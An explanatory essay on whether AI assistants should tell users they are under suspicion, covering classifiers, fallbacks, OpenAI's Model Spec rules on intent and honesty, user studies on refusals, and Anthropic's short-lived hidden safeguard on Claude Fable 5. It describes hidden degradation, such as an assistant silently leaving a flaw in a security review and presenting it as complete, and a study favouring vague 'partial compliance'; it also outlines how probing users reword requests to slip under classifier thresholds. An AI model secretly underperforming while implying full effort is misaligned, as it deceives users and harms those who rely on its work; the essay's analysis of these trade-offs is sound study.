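# Should an AI assistant disclose that it has grown suspicious of the user?

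## What changes when an assistant suspects a user

A few users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude want help with a crime or an attack. When something in a user's words or history looks dangerous, the assistant may refuse more requests, say less, or hand the conversation to a different model, and the company behind it may put extra checks on the user's account. A defensive state is any lasting change of this sort that makes an assistant or its product more restrictive because of suspicion about the user. Companies have to decide whether to tell the user about it, whether the user can get it reversed, and whether it should expire automatically.

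"Suspicion" here means that text in a language model's input, or a score from another program, has made a restrictive response more likely, whether or not the model feels distrust.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his neighbor's dog barks all night and that he is going to poison it. The assistant urges him to cool off and suggests talking to the neighbor. He drops the subject and starts discussing his garden. A few messages later, he asks which common border plants are toxic to dogs.

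From someone with no such history, this is an ordinary question that dog owners ask before they plant anything. After the remark, he may mean it, or he may have been venting and may own a dog himself. The assistant might answer in full, refuse, or name a few plants without saying how dangerous each one is, and he might never notice the omission. The product might stop the reply halfway or have another model write it. If he comes back next week for help with a spreadsheet, the company may still be watching his account more closely.

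The trigger is whatever words, pattern or history caused the defensive state. Here it was presumably the remark about poison, though the user can't be sure. If he was only venting, he is a false positive, an innocent user whom the safeguards treat as suspicious.

### Where a defensive state sits

The simplest place for a suspicion to persist is the text of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how it wants its models to behave, defines the model's input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source: OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, the assistant or a software tool. At every turn the model processes the list again and writes the next message. No separate record of the man with the garden is needed, because his threat and the assistant's reply stay in the list, and both can affect everything the model writes afterwards. When it is unclear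 whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, with some allowance for the time between messages. That rule concerns which instructions still apply, but a model that read the whole conversation this way would also take the threat into account when answering the question about plants.

This kind of suspicion lasts as long as the text that prompted it stays in the conversation. A new conversation starts without that text, unless a memory feature brings in material from old chats. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts part of the history. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts remain. A user may therefore be unable to tell whether a suspicious remark still counts against him.

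Companies also use the system prompt, a block of text placed before every conversation, to tell their models how to act when a conversation seems risky. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 appears in English in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a page of its Korean documentation. In it, Anthropic advises the model that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off", and instructs it to maintain certain refusals for the rest of the conversation. An earlier prompt from April 2026, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, described shorter replies as safer "for the user". Anthropic had removed those three words by September, possibly just to shorten the text.

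An assistant can deliberately say less instead of refusing. OpenAI explains why with a question about fireworks, which might come from someone preparing a July 4th display, a student with a school project, or a person building explosives. A model that can only comply in full or refuse has no good response. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to what it calls safe completion in September 2025, expecting responses near a safety boundary to become more helpful and transparent. Partial answers are better for innocent users than refusals, but a user may not notice that an answer is partial, as they would notice a refusal. Hidden degradation means deliberately giving a weaker answer while letting the user think it is the assistant's best. A partial answer is not hidden degradation if the assistant tells the user that it has left something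 out.

Other safeguards, called classifiers, are automated systems that run outside the model. They score requests or replies for risk and can block or redirect them. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and several other Claude models come with classifiers that can decline a request, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. The developer's program then receives a normal response with the code "refusal" and a category that names the policy area. If the program resends the request to a different Claude model, that model will usually answer it. This is called a fallback when the second model is less capable. A block that affects only one request is not a defensive state, but it becomes one if the product keeps the rest of the conversation on the substitute model, or if the classifier scores the whole conversation every time and so scores the same remark again.

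A classifier can also leave the request alone and change the model's input. Anthropic tells its model that it may send reminders or warnings when a classifier fires or another condition is met. It publicly names six kinds, including cyber_warning, ethics_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic adds the last of these to the end of the user's message, where the user does not see it. Reminders never loosen the model's restrictions. Because a user could type an imitation of one, Anthropic also asks the model to be cautious with tagged text in the user's turn that claims to come from the company. Not every reminder implies suspicion, since the one for long conversations is meant to help the model keep to its instructions.

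The third place is the user's account. An account-level check restricts the user across conversations, so starting a new chat does not clear it. OpenAI deliberately leaves much to these checks. Spam and scams, for example, depend on what a person does with a text after the model has written it, which the model has no access to. The company may block specific requests, watch for unusual activity and act on reports, and it notes that the model often lacks the context to judge such cases. It also runs automated monitoring for breaches of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

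A company can approve an account for extra access as well as flag it as suspicious. In August 2026 OpenAI opened two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to approved cybersecurity defenders, according to its *Changelog*. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safety measures. It supplies the same underlying model without those measures, called Mythos 5.1, only to approved organizations.

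Those extra measures apply to every Fable user, which makes a refusal harder to interpret. Much of an assistant's caution has nothing to do with the individual user. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt strengthened the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare model that developers reach through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Everyone on claude.ai gets those instructions, so a refusal there may come from a rule for all users or from a judgment about one of them, and it may look the same in both cases.

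### What the model can report

If the man asks whether the assistant is holding back because of what he wrote, the accuracy of its reply depends on where its defensive state is located.

If the suspicion came from a remark in the conversation, the model has that remark in its input and can point to it, though its account of its own reasons may not be accurate. If a classifier has sent a reminder, the model has that too. But if a classifier has blocked a reply, the model may have no trace of the block. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, another developer guide, shows a blocked reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that begins with the word "Hello" and stops, with a refusal code attached. The classifier cut the model off, and no explanatory message came with the code. Anthropic left it to the developer to tell the user something suitable.

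The sample in Anthropic's later documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, includes the category "cyber" and one line explaining that the request could enable cyber harm. The developer's program receives this information, and the user learns of it only if the developer passes it on. The developer must also reset the conversation before continuing, for instance by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the refusal. After that, the model's input contains no sign of the refusal, and the same is true for a substitute model that receives the same request.

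The model has only the account-level information that the company puts into the conversation. Sometimes the developer has no more information than the model does. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages to steer the assistant, and warns that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

A notice is a message from the product, which has the records, telling the user that a restriction applies, with or without a reason. An admission by the model differs because the model can report only what is in its input. If a user asks about a restriction and the model says there is none, the answer may describe the input fairly and still be wrong about the product. Training a model to be candid about suspicion would therefore address only part of the problem. For blocks and account-level checks, the duty to disclose, if there is one, falls on the company or the developer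 of the application.

ChatGPT's handling of distress lies somewhere between the two. In October 2025 OpenAI was routing sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model it considered better suited to them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked. The model therefore had accurate information to pass on, but users had to think to ask for it.

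### When stated intent changes the answer

OpenAI's Model Spec has unusually specific rules on what a model should do with evidence of bad intent, including two examples about the volume of a sphere. The model should refuse when a user asks for help building a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 meter and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. If the user asks only for the volume of the same bomb, the model should answer with the school formula (4/3)πr³, which gives about 4.19 cubic meters.

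The formula for a sphere's volume is the same whether or not the user mentions a bomb, and anyone can look it up, so refusing does little to keep the information from a would-be bomber. OpenAI instead justifies the refusal by saying that helping someone who has indicated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. For the same reason, OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model declines to help with the bomb and then offers the volume of "a sphere" as a harmless substitute.

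Without such a statement, OpenAI asks the model, under the heading "Assume best intentions", to read ambiguous requests charitably and not to judge the user. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer, even though a thief could send the same message, but the model should not give tips for getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI accepts that some people will exploit this and treats it as misuse by the user, which may lead to action against their account. The charitable reading therefore depends partly on checks outside the conversation, which the user is less likely to see.

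The model also may not ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. When a user mentions a bomb without any sign of wanting one, asking whether they plan to build it counts as a violation. OpenAI does not explain why, but one likely reason is that the answer would be of little use, since a person who means harm can just say no. The rule also means that an innocent user loses a chance to explain. A shop assistant who has doubts about a customer can ask a question and hear the explanation, but the model has to settle the doubt by itself, and its answer may or may not show what it concluded.

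The rules apply less clearly to the man and the dog than to the bomb examples. The man did state an intention, but he did so several messages earlier, in anger, and without asking for help. OpenAI gives an example of a user who writes that he wants to shoot someone but doesn't ask for help, and it prefers a reply that addresses his anger to a bare refusal. A strict reader would connect the man's threat to his later question and refuse, while a charitable reader would take the threat as a figure of speech and list the plants. The rules on intent leave that choice to judgment. They neither require nor forbid the model to tell him that his earlier remark changed its answer.

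These rules come from the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has revised twice since. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 revision dealt with teenagers again and with false premises in questions, and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI lists no change to the treatment of intent in either revision, though it mentions other small edits in both.

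Models do not follow the Model Spec perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe report on 596 short test conversations covering all its policy sections. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87 percent of them and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84 percent, against 72 percent for the older GPT-4o. The tests used simple, everyday requests, with no attempt to trick the model, and the percentages are not weighted by how often each situation arises or how much it matters. Still, because models sometimes break the published rules, a user who has read them cannot confidently tell from them whether a particular answer reflects suspicion or an ordinary mistake.

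### What there is to disclose

"Telling the user" can mean several things, and a company can do some of them without the others. For the man in the garden, they might look like this.

| What the notice discloses | What he would read |
|---|---|
| That the assistant limited its help | This answer leaves some information out. |
| The category of concern | The missing part could help someone harm an animal. |
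| The trigger | You wrote earlier that you would poison your neighbor's dog. |
| Whether the restriction continues | Questions about poisons will get the same treatment for the rest of this chat. |

Existing practice already treats these disclosures separately. In the refusal that OpenAI recommends for a would-be bomber, the assistant says it cannot help calculate quantities for explosives. He learns that there is a limit and roughly what it covers, but not that his own first sentence led to the refusal. For refusals on child-safety grounds, Anthropic tells its model to state the principle but not which cues triggered the refusal, where the line is or what test it applied. In the same prompt, Anthropic asks for more openness with users who have mental health symptoms, at least about the concern itself, by telling the model to share its worries with them. How a user can continue after a block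 gets the least attention. Anthropic tells developers how to clear the conversation, but that advice is not meant for users.

An innocent user most needs to know what triggered the suspicion and how long the restriction will last. If the man knows that the remark about poison was the trigger, he can explain that he has a puppy, and if he knows that the restriction ends with the chat, he can open a new one. The same two facts can also help an attacker. Someone who is probing, or sending many requests to find a safeguard's limits, might need fewer requests if the assistant names the trigger. Someone attempting a multi-turn jailbreak, which seeks forbidden help over several messages, could benefit from knowing that the assistant has become wary and which message made it so.

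Disclosing a restriction is also separate from lifting it. An appeal, a request that someone review and lift a restriction, is hard to make without knowing that the restriction exists. But suspicion can decay without any notice to the user, meaning that it weakens over turns or time when nothing new supports it. A company could disclose none of its assistant's defensive states and still let each one lapse within the hour.

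There are three main positions on what to tell the user. The first is to say that a restriction applies and what caused it, so that someone wrongly suspected can understand the change and contest it. The second is to say nothing, because any sign of suspicion helps the people the safeguard is meant to stop. The third is to disclose the restriction, and perhaps the broad category of concern, but keep the trigger secret.

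## The case for telling the user

Separate arguments about honesty, reliance and fairness support telling users that an assistant has grown suspicious of them, but the arguments call for different amounts of disclosure.

Suppose a security engineer at a payments company asks an assistant to find and fix every flaw in the code that handles password resets. Earlier in the conversation, she asked how an attacker might use a reset link to take over someone's account, because she wanted to write a test for it. The two requests together make the assistant suspicious. It fixes two small flaws but leaves a third, which lets anyone reuse an old reset link, because pointing it out would also help an attacker. Then it returns the code as if the review were complete. She reads the changes, finds them sensible and deploys the code with the third flaw still in it.

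### Honesty

This is hidden degradation, and the argument that it is dishonest has four premises:

1. When an assistant answers a request and mentions no limit, the user will reasonably take the answer to be its best attempt.
2. The answer is not its best attempt, because the assistant held something back on purpose.
3. One sentence would correct the user's belief, and the assistant leaves it out.
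4. Anyone who deliberately gives another person a false belief, or knowingly leaves in place one that they produced, deceives that person.

It follows that the assistant deceived the engineer, even if every sentence it wrote was true. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's *The Intent to Deceive* (1977) distinguishes causing a false belief from merely allowing one. Silence can do either, and many people would judge allowing a false belief less harshly. But the assistant caused the engineer's false belief, because she had no opinion about the repaired code until the assistant gave it to her.

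Warning everyone in advance that answers on risky subjects may be incomplete would not fully answer this argument, because a general warning does not identify the incomplete answers. It would give users less reason to assume a full effort, and OpenAI accepts a similar point about satire, where an invented statistic is not a lie if the user asked for one and does not expect the truth. But the engineer would still have to doubt every security review she received or, more likely, she would forget the warning.

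The argument supports only the conclusion that an assistant must not hide the effects of its suspicion, or deny the suspicion when the user asks. The assistant need not volunteer the suspicion. The engineer's false belief is about her code, and a sentence such as "I have not covered every way of misusing reset links" would correct it without mentioning suspicion. Similarly, a pharmacist who doubts a prescription may not hand over a weaker drug under the same label, but she can be honest without telling the customer she thinks he forged it. If he asks whether she suspects this, she can decline to answer, but she can't say no. Honesty has little bearing on restrictions that don't change the answers, such as closer monitoring of an account, unless the company denies them.

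OpenAI's own standard, the Model Spec, is somewhat more demanding. It counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. It also asks the model to be forthright about its actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". That covers leaving a known flaw in place, but probably not a private suspicion that the user is dishonest, until the suspicion changes what the assistant does.

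### Does OpenAI's rule on quiet instructions cover suspicion?

The Model Spec's section on confidential information has a more specific rule. When higher-level instructions materially change an answer, the model must not quietly apply them in a way that would mislead the user. Where honesty requires it, the model should acknowledge the conflict in broad terms without referring to the instructions. Instructions explicitly marked confidential are an exception.

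OpenAI illustrates the rule with a developer who wants only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance as about 150 million kilometers. OpenAI considers it misleading to give the kilometers without comment, even though any reader can see the unit. The engineer needs the warning far more, because she can't see what is missing from her code.

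The rule covers instructions, and suspicion is a conclusion about a person, but suspicion changes an answer through an instruction about how to act on it. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the status of that instruction. If the assistant holds back because of the Model Spec's ban on facilitating illicit behavior, the instruction is public and the rule applies. If OpenAI asks for extra care in a system message, the rule still applies unless OpenAI has marked the message as confidential. The assistant should keep the wording of system messages private by default, but it may not lie to protect a message that is only implicitly confidential.

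The rule itself allows OpenAI to mark every instruction about suspicion as confidential, which would be a large loophole. The Model Spec narrows it by ranking the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing the confidential information. Passing off a weakened review as a full one is a lie of omission, so the model should prefer a refusal wherever the refusal does not itself reveal the secret, and "I can't complete this review" reveals very little.

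A refusal can sometimes reveal the information it is meant to withhold. OpenAI gives the example of a user who describes a procedure with several chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for it, hoping to confirm that it makes a weapon. If the model refused only when the guess was right, its refusal would confirm the guess. OpenAI therefore prefers that the model say it is not aware of any such use, and openly calls this a lie of omission. It also permits untruthful answers, as a last resort, to someone who is clearly acting in bad faith to extract hidden instructions. Neither exception covers the engineer, who is not trying to confirm a secret, and the second also requires clear bad faith, which is more than suspicion.

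OpenAI has a stricter disclosure rule for omissions that local law requires beyond the Model Spec's own limits. The model must state in each response that it left something out, what type of information it was, and why. The Model Spec has no equally detailed rule for omissions that come from doubts about a user, possibly because a notice about the law accuses nobody and tells an attacker little about the safeguards.

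### Reliance

Silence would do harm even if honesty didn't matter, because people act on the answers they get. The engineer decides how thoroughly to test her code, and whether to ask a colleague to check it, based on how complete she thinks the review was. If the assistant weakens its review without telling her, she will be as confident as she would be after a full one, and may check less than she would have with no help at all. Much of the risk falls on her customers, who never spoke to the assistant.

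A refusal might delay her by an hour, after which she would run a scanning tool, try another assistant or call a colleague. A partial answer with a warning would delay her less, since she would have two repairs and know to look for more. If the assistant silently omits the flaw, the old links still work and she has no reason to look for it. If she is an attacker, all three responses withhold the same flaw from her. The extra benefit of silence is therefore that an attacker learns less about the safeguard.

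The case for telling the user is stronger when more depends on the answer. A weak limerick does no harm, but if the man who threatened his neighbor's dog was only venting and has a puppy of his own, a list of plants that omits how dangerous each one is could lead him to plant one that harms the puppy. The case is weaker when the user can easily test the answer, though omissions are hard to detect by testing.

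People notice some bad answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers and invented wrong ones. Four of the five groups also saw refusals. Participants rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, yet they were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. The wrong answers contained false statements that a reader might recognize. The engineer's repaired code may contain none, so users would probably notice that kind of weakness less often.

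The refusals also had no measurable effect on how accurate participants thought the remaining answers were. If that holds in real use, occasional open refusals do not make users more watchful about an assistant's other answers, so each limited answer would need its own warning.

### What users prefer

Users often react better to a vague answer than to an open refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to judge eight exchanges each. Participants imagined an innocent or malicious purpose for a neutral-sounding request, such as one for classic jokes, then read a prepared answer that ranged from a flat refusal to full help. One type of answer, which the researchers call partial compliance, sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague and never mentions a refusal, creating an "illusion of compliance". Participants liked only full help more, and partial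 compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

This is very close to hidden degradation, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. The participants' ratings are weak support for it, because they rated each answer immediately and never had to use it. The engineer would also have been content on the afternoon she deployed her code. A better test would have people rate the answers again after acting on them or learning that the assistant had held back. Still, answers that declined openly and offered related information scored worse in the experiment than vague ones, though better than flat refusals.

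Companies have a commercial reason to care about this. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users were less likely to send another message when the model's first reply was a refusal. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment in two large collections of real conversations, covering 15 models. Of the 13 combinations of model and data that allowed a precise estimate, seven showed a drop after a refusal, ranging from about 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the other models are old too, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

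Kireyev also cites a 2025 study by Pasch, based on about 50,000 votes in which people compared answers from two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36 to 8 percent.

A company that loses users when it refuses openly has an incentive to limit help in ways they won't notice. This is a reason to have an explicit rule against hidden limits instead of relying on user ratings. Leaving can have some benefit for users, because someone who stops writing after a refusal may have gone to look for help elsewhere, as the engineer would have done if she had known. Conversation logs can't show how often that happens.

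Openness may also do less lasting damage than these numbers suggest. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, all five groups gave the assistant similar overall ratings, whether or not it had refused. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the assistant that never refused. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, a brief explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations cited missing or conflicting information, so one that cited suspicion might do worse. But the results suggest that users will accept a notice more readily if they seldom see one.

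### Fairness

The argument from fairness starts from the engineer's position as someone under suspicion:

1. Giving someone less help because of what they may intend is a judgment about that person, and it costs them something.
2. The judgment may be mistaken, and the person often has information that would show this.
3. People who bear the cost of such a judgment should have a chance to answer it.
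4. Nobody can answer a judgment they do not know about.

The engineer could explain her earlier question by showing the test she was writing. Since OpenAI's model may not ask about her intent, a notice may be the only thing that prompts her to explain.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument about the company's rules as a whole. It gives fairness as one reason for making intended model behavior public, since users should be able to find out why an AI system treats them as it does, and to question it. But a published rule mainly lets the engineer object to the rule, and she may well agree that an assistant should not help people break into accounts. Her complaint is that it treated her as one of them, which she can't raise until she knows it happened. The Model Spec also covers only the model's behavior, and OpenAI treats monitoring and policy enforcement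 as separate parts of the product. An account-level check could therefore affect her without falling under the Model Spec's honesty rules.

Fairness calls for more disclosure than honesty or reliance does. The engineer needs to know only that the review is incomplete, and roughly where, to protect her customers, but she also needs to know what made the assistant suspicious if she is to defend herself. Fairness also calls for disclosing restrictions that don't affect the answers, if they disadvantage the user in some way.

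Critics can most easily dispute the claim that the engineer deserves a chance to answer the suspicion. An AI company is not a court, and a shop may turn a customer away without a hearing. The engineer can go to a competitor, but only if she knows that the assistant has limited its help, so the objection still allows for a notice that gives no reason. The objection is also weaker when the restriction stays on an account that someone needs for work. The value of a hearing depends on how often innocent people come under suspicion and whether appeals correct the mistakes. If errors were rare and appeals useless, learning what triggered the suspicion would tell her that the assistant had misjudged her but do little else for her.

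### Can telling someone of a suspicion wrong them?

An innocent person may feel insulted by a notice of suspicion. Some philosophers think the suspicion itself can wrong that person, while others hold that only actions can wrong people. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder's *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) describes a recovering alcoholic who comes home sober from a reception, smelling of wine that someone else spilled. The spouse smells the wine and concludes that the drinking has started again. The evidence is good and the spouse has not yet done anything, but an apology still seems due.

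Whether suspicion alone can wrong the engineer makes little difference to whether she should get a notice. If it can, silence only keeps her from finding out, and if only actions can wrong her, the assistant has already acted by giving her weaker help. It is doubtful that a language model has the kind of beliefs that could wrong someone, but the company is responsible for how she is treated either way. A notice can still harm her by insulting or frightening her. She might wonder who else will see that the system flagged her, and stop asking legitimate questions about attacks.

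Current models are not especially tactful when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models and analyzed the refusals. About 70 percent gave an ethical reason, which places the blame on the user's request. Another 23 percent gave no reason, and only 6 percent cited the model's own rules or policies. The study's OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in at most 4 percent. Even when the subject was suicide or self-harm, around 40 percent of refusals presented the request as wrong.

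An expression of concern can also contain an accusation. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested professional support for anyone having thoughts of harming others. A crime writer might find that suggestion more offensive than a plain refusal. Li and colleagues did not test how users react to such wording. Some evidence comes from chatbots that challenge people's choices. One participant in *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, felt "offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed".

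People who use an assistant for emotional support can be especially sensitive to refusals. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of the 53. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the psychological impact of refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, both close to the midpoint. The two groups together expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit discussions, most of them negative, which may have lowered the ratings.

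Both groups in the interviews wanted the assistant to disclose its limits before refusing any request. Doing so would avoid accusing anyone, but it would not have helped the engineer, who needed to know that one particular answer was incomplete.

None of these studies tested how innocent people react when an assistant says it suspects them, so their reactions are still a guess. The wording would probably matter. If the assistant says "I suspect you of planning a break-in," it makes a claim about the engineer's intentions with little evidence. It could instead say "I left out part of this review because you asked earlier about taking over accounts," which gives her the information she needs without that claim. Citing company policy might sound gentler still, but it could mislead her. If another user would have received the full review, "our rules don't allow this" suggests that everyone gets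 the same answer, and she would not think to explain why she had asked.

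## The case for saying nothing

Defenders of silence start from the problem that a company can't notify only innocent users, because if it could tell them apart from attackers, it wouldn't need the restriction. A notice telling the security engineer that her review is incomplete would also tell someone planning to break into accounts that a safeguard has stopped him. Defenders add that a company can aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, so that it catches fewer innocent people, and that an accusation can itself do harm.

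### How secrecy could spare innocent users

Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous each request is from 0 to 100, and nearly everything the company running it wants to stop scores above 80. If users can't see when the classifier acts, the company can set the limit at 80. If every block comes with a notice, someone who is probing can reword his request until it scores 79 and the notice disappears, and the answer may still contain most of what he wanted. To prevent this, the company lowers the limit to 60, so that he has to remove too much from his request for the answer to be of much use. But the visible safeguard now also blocks requests that score between 60 and 80, most of which come from innocent people.

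The people in that band would get full answers under a hidden safeguard and refusals under a visible one. Silence therefore benefits some innocent users, even if it harms others.

The argument assumes that attackers learn a lot from notices, which would have to be measured, and that a hidden safeguard stays hidden. The second assumption is doubtful when users can test what they receive. Weakened code is less obvious than a refusal, but users may discover the weakness when they run the code and measure the result.

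Silence also avoids a confrontation. If the man who threatened his neighbor's dog meant it, a reminder of his threat might make him angrier or send him to a less careful assistant. If he was only venting, the reminder would insult him. Banks also sometimes have to keep quiet about a suspicion, but they do so to protect an investigation.

The English prompt on Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page, tells Claude to avoid claims about anyone's motivation, including the user's, because Claude can't verify what users write. A model that follows this rule will not tell the man that he is planning to poison a dog, but it can still tell him that its list of plants is incomplete. The risk of offending him is a much stronger reason to keep quiet about the suspicion than about the incomplete list.

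### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard in June 2026. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When one flagged a request in the Claude app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic originally described a different safeguard in Fable's system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Fable would answer these requests itself, but less well, instead of passing them to another model, and users would not see the safeguard.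 *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

Anthropic named three methods. It could modify the prompt, which is the text the model receives; use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes; or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behavior by training a small number of new or existing weights. Steering and fine-tuning leave nothing in the conversation for the model to read, so Claude might have been unable to answer accurately if a user asked whether it was holding back.

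Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. In a longer excerpt quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company also expected little change in the model's behavior outside this area and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was especially worried about rivals in China. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban holds back only the companies that obey it. That is a reason to enforce the ban, but it supports open refusal as much as covert enforcement. Anthropic kept its sentence about this worry almost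 unchanged when it rewrote the passage to describe a visible safeguard.

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their objections for *Fortune* in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase its own power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that becomes "a bit dumb" when an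 Alzheimer's researcher reaches the AI part of the work.

Only some of these objections are about secrecy. Howard's and most of Neyshabur's would apply equally to a restriction that every user could see. Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view from Howard. He considered Anthropic's reasons for keeping Fable away from rival developers legitimate but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions a more practical complaint, that researchers were paying for a model that didn't do what they expected.

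Engadget also reported that researchers had noticed the limit in use and that Anthropic had left it out of the documentation. Anthropic did document the limit, and it is doubtful that researchers noticed it in use. The critics Goldman quotes were reacting to the system card, and none of them describes noticing a weakened answer from Fable. They had less than a day to find one, and the safeguard's design would have made that difficult anyway.

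Anthropic gave way almost at once, telling *Fortune* and *Wired* on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible and apologizing for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a post from the company's developer account announcing that, from that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Users would see this every time, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

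Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the replacement under June 11. It also reports that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as possible signs of distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress. Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's extra safeguards, preferred the visible replacement when Anthropic consulted it, though it still had some concerns. The prototypes matter to users because they suggest that it takes some care to weaken a model in one area without damaging its reasoning more generally.

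The hidden safeguard can have operated for only a few days, because Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 to comply with US export controls and didn't restore them until July 1. Later prompts don't make clear whether Anthropic kept the visible version. On July 24, Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" as the subjects of Fable 5's additional safety measures. By November 9, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed only biology and cybersecurity for the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction on AI development, or just shortened the description.

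### Was the hidden version kinder to innocent users?

Anthropic defended its first choice, an invisible safeguard, by arguing that it could be narrower than a visible one. Its developers wrote that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. They said the narrower safeguard let the company release Fable quickly "with very few false positives". When Anthropic reversed the policy, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

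Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that the hidden safeguard did less harm to innocent users than the visible one. The total harm is the number of innocent users caught multiplied by the average harm to each, and that average may differ because the two versions do different things to the people they catch. Anthropic argues that the hidden version catches fewer innocent users, but leaves out how much each version harms them.

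Suppose the visible safeguard catches 100 innocent researchers, and each loses an hour switching to another model, for a total of 100 hours. The hidden safeguard catches only five, but each trusts a poor answer and spends a 40-hour week on a training run that could never have worked, for a total of 200 hours. If each of the five loses only ten hours, the total falls to 50, and the hidden safeguard does less harm.

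Anthropic's test of Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, gives some evidence of how much a visible fallback reduces performance. In 20.9 percent of the trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the work. Fable scored 84.3 percent, against 88 percent for Mythos 5. If the fallbacks explain the whole gap, they caused about 18 extra failures for every 100 trials they affected. That is a real loss, but in most of the affected trials the substitute model did no worse. Fallbacks are also much rarer in ordinary use, where Anthropic says Fable's safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

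There is no comparable figure for the hidden safeguard. Anthropic has not published how much worse the weakened answers were or how long people relied on them. The 0.03 percent estimate includes everyone the safeguard would affect, rightly or wrongly, so it doesn't show how many of them would be innocent. It also can't be compared with the 5 percent figure, which counts sessions and covers other subjects.

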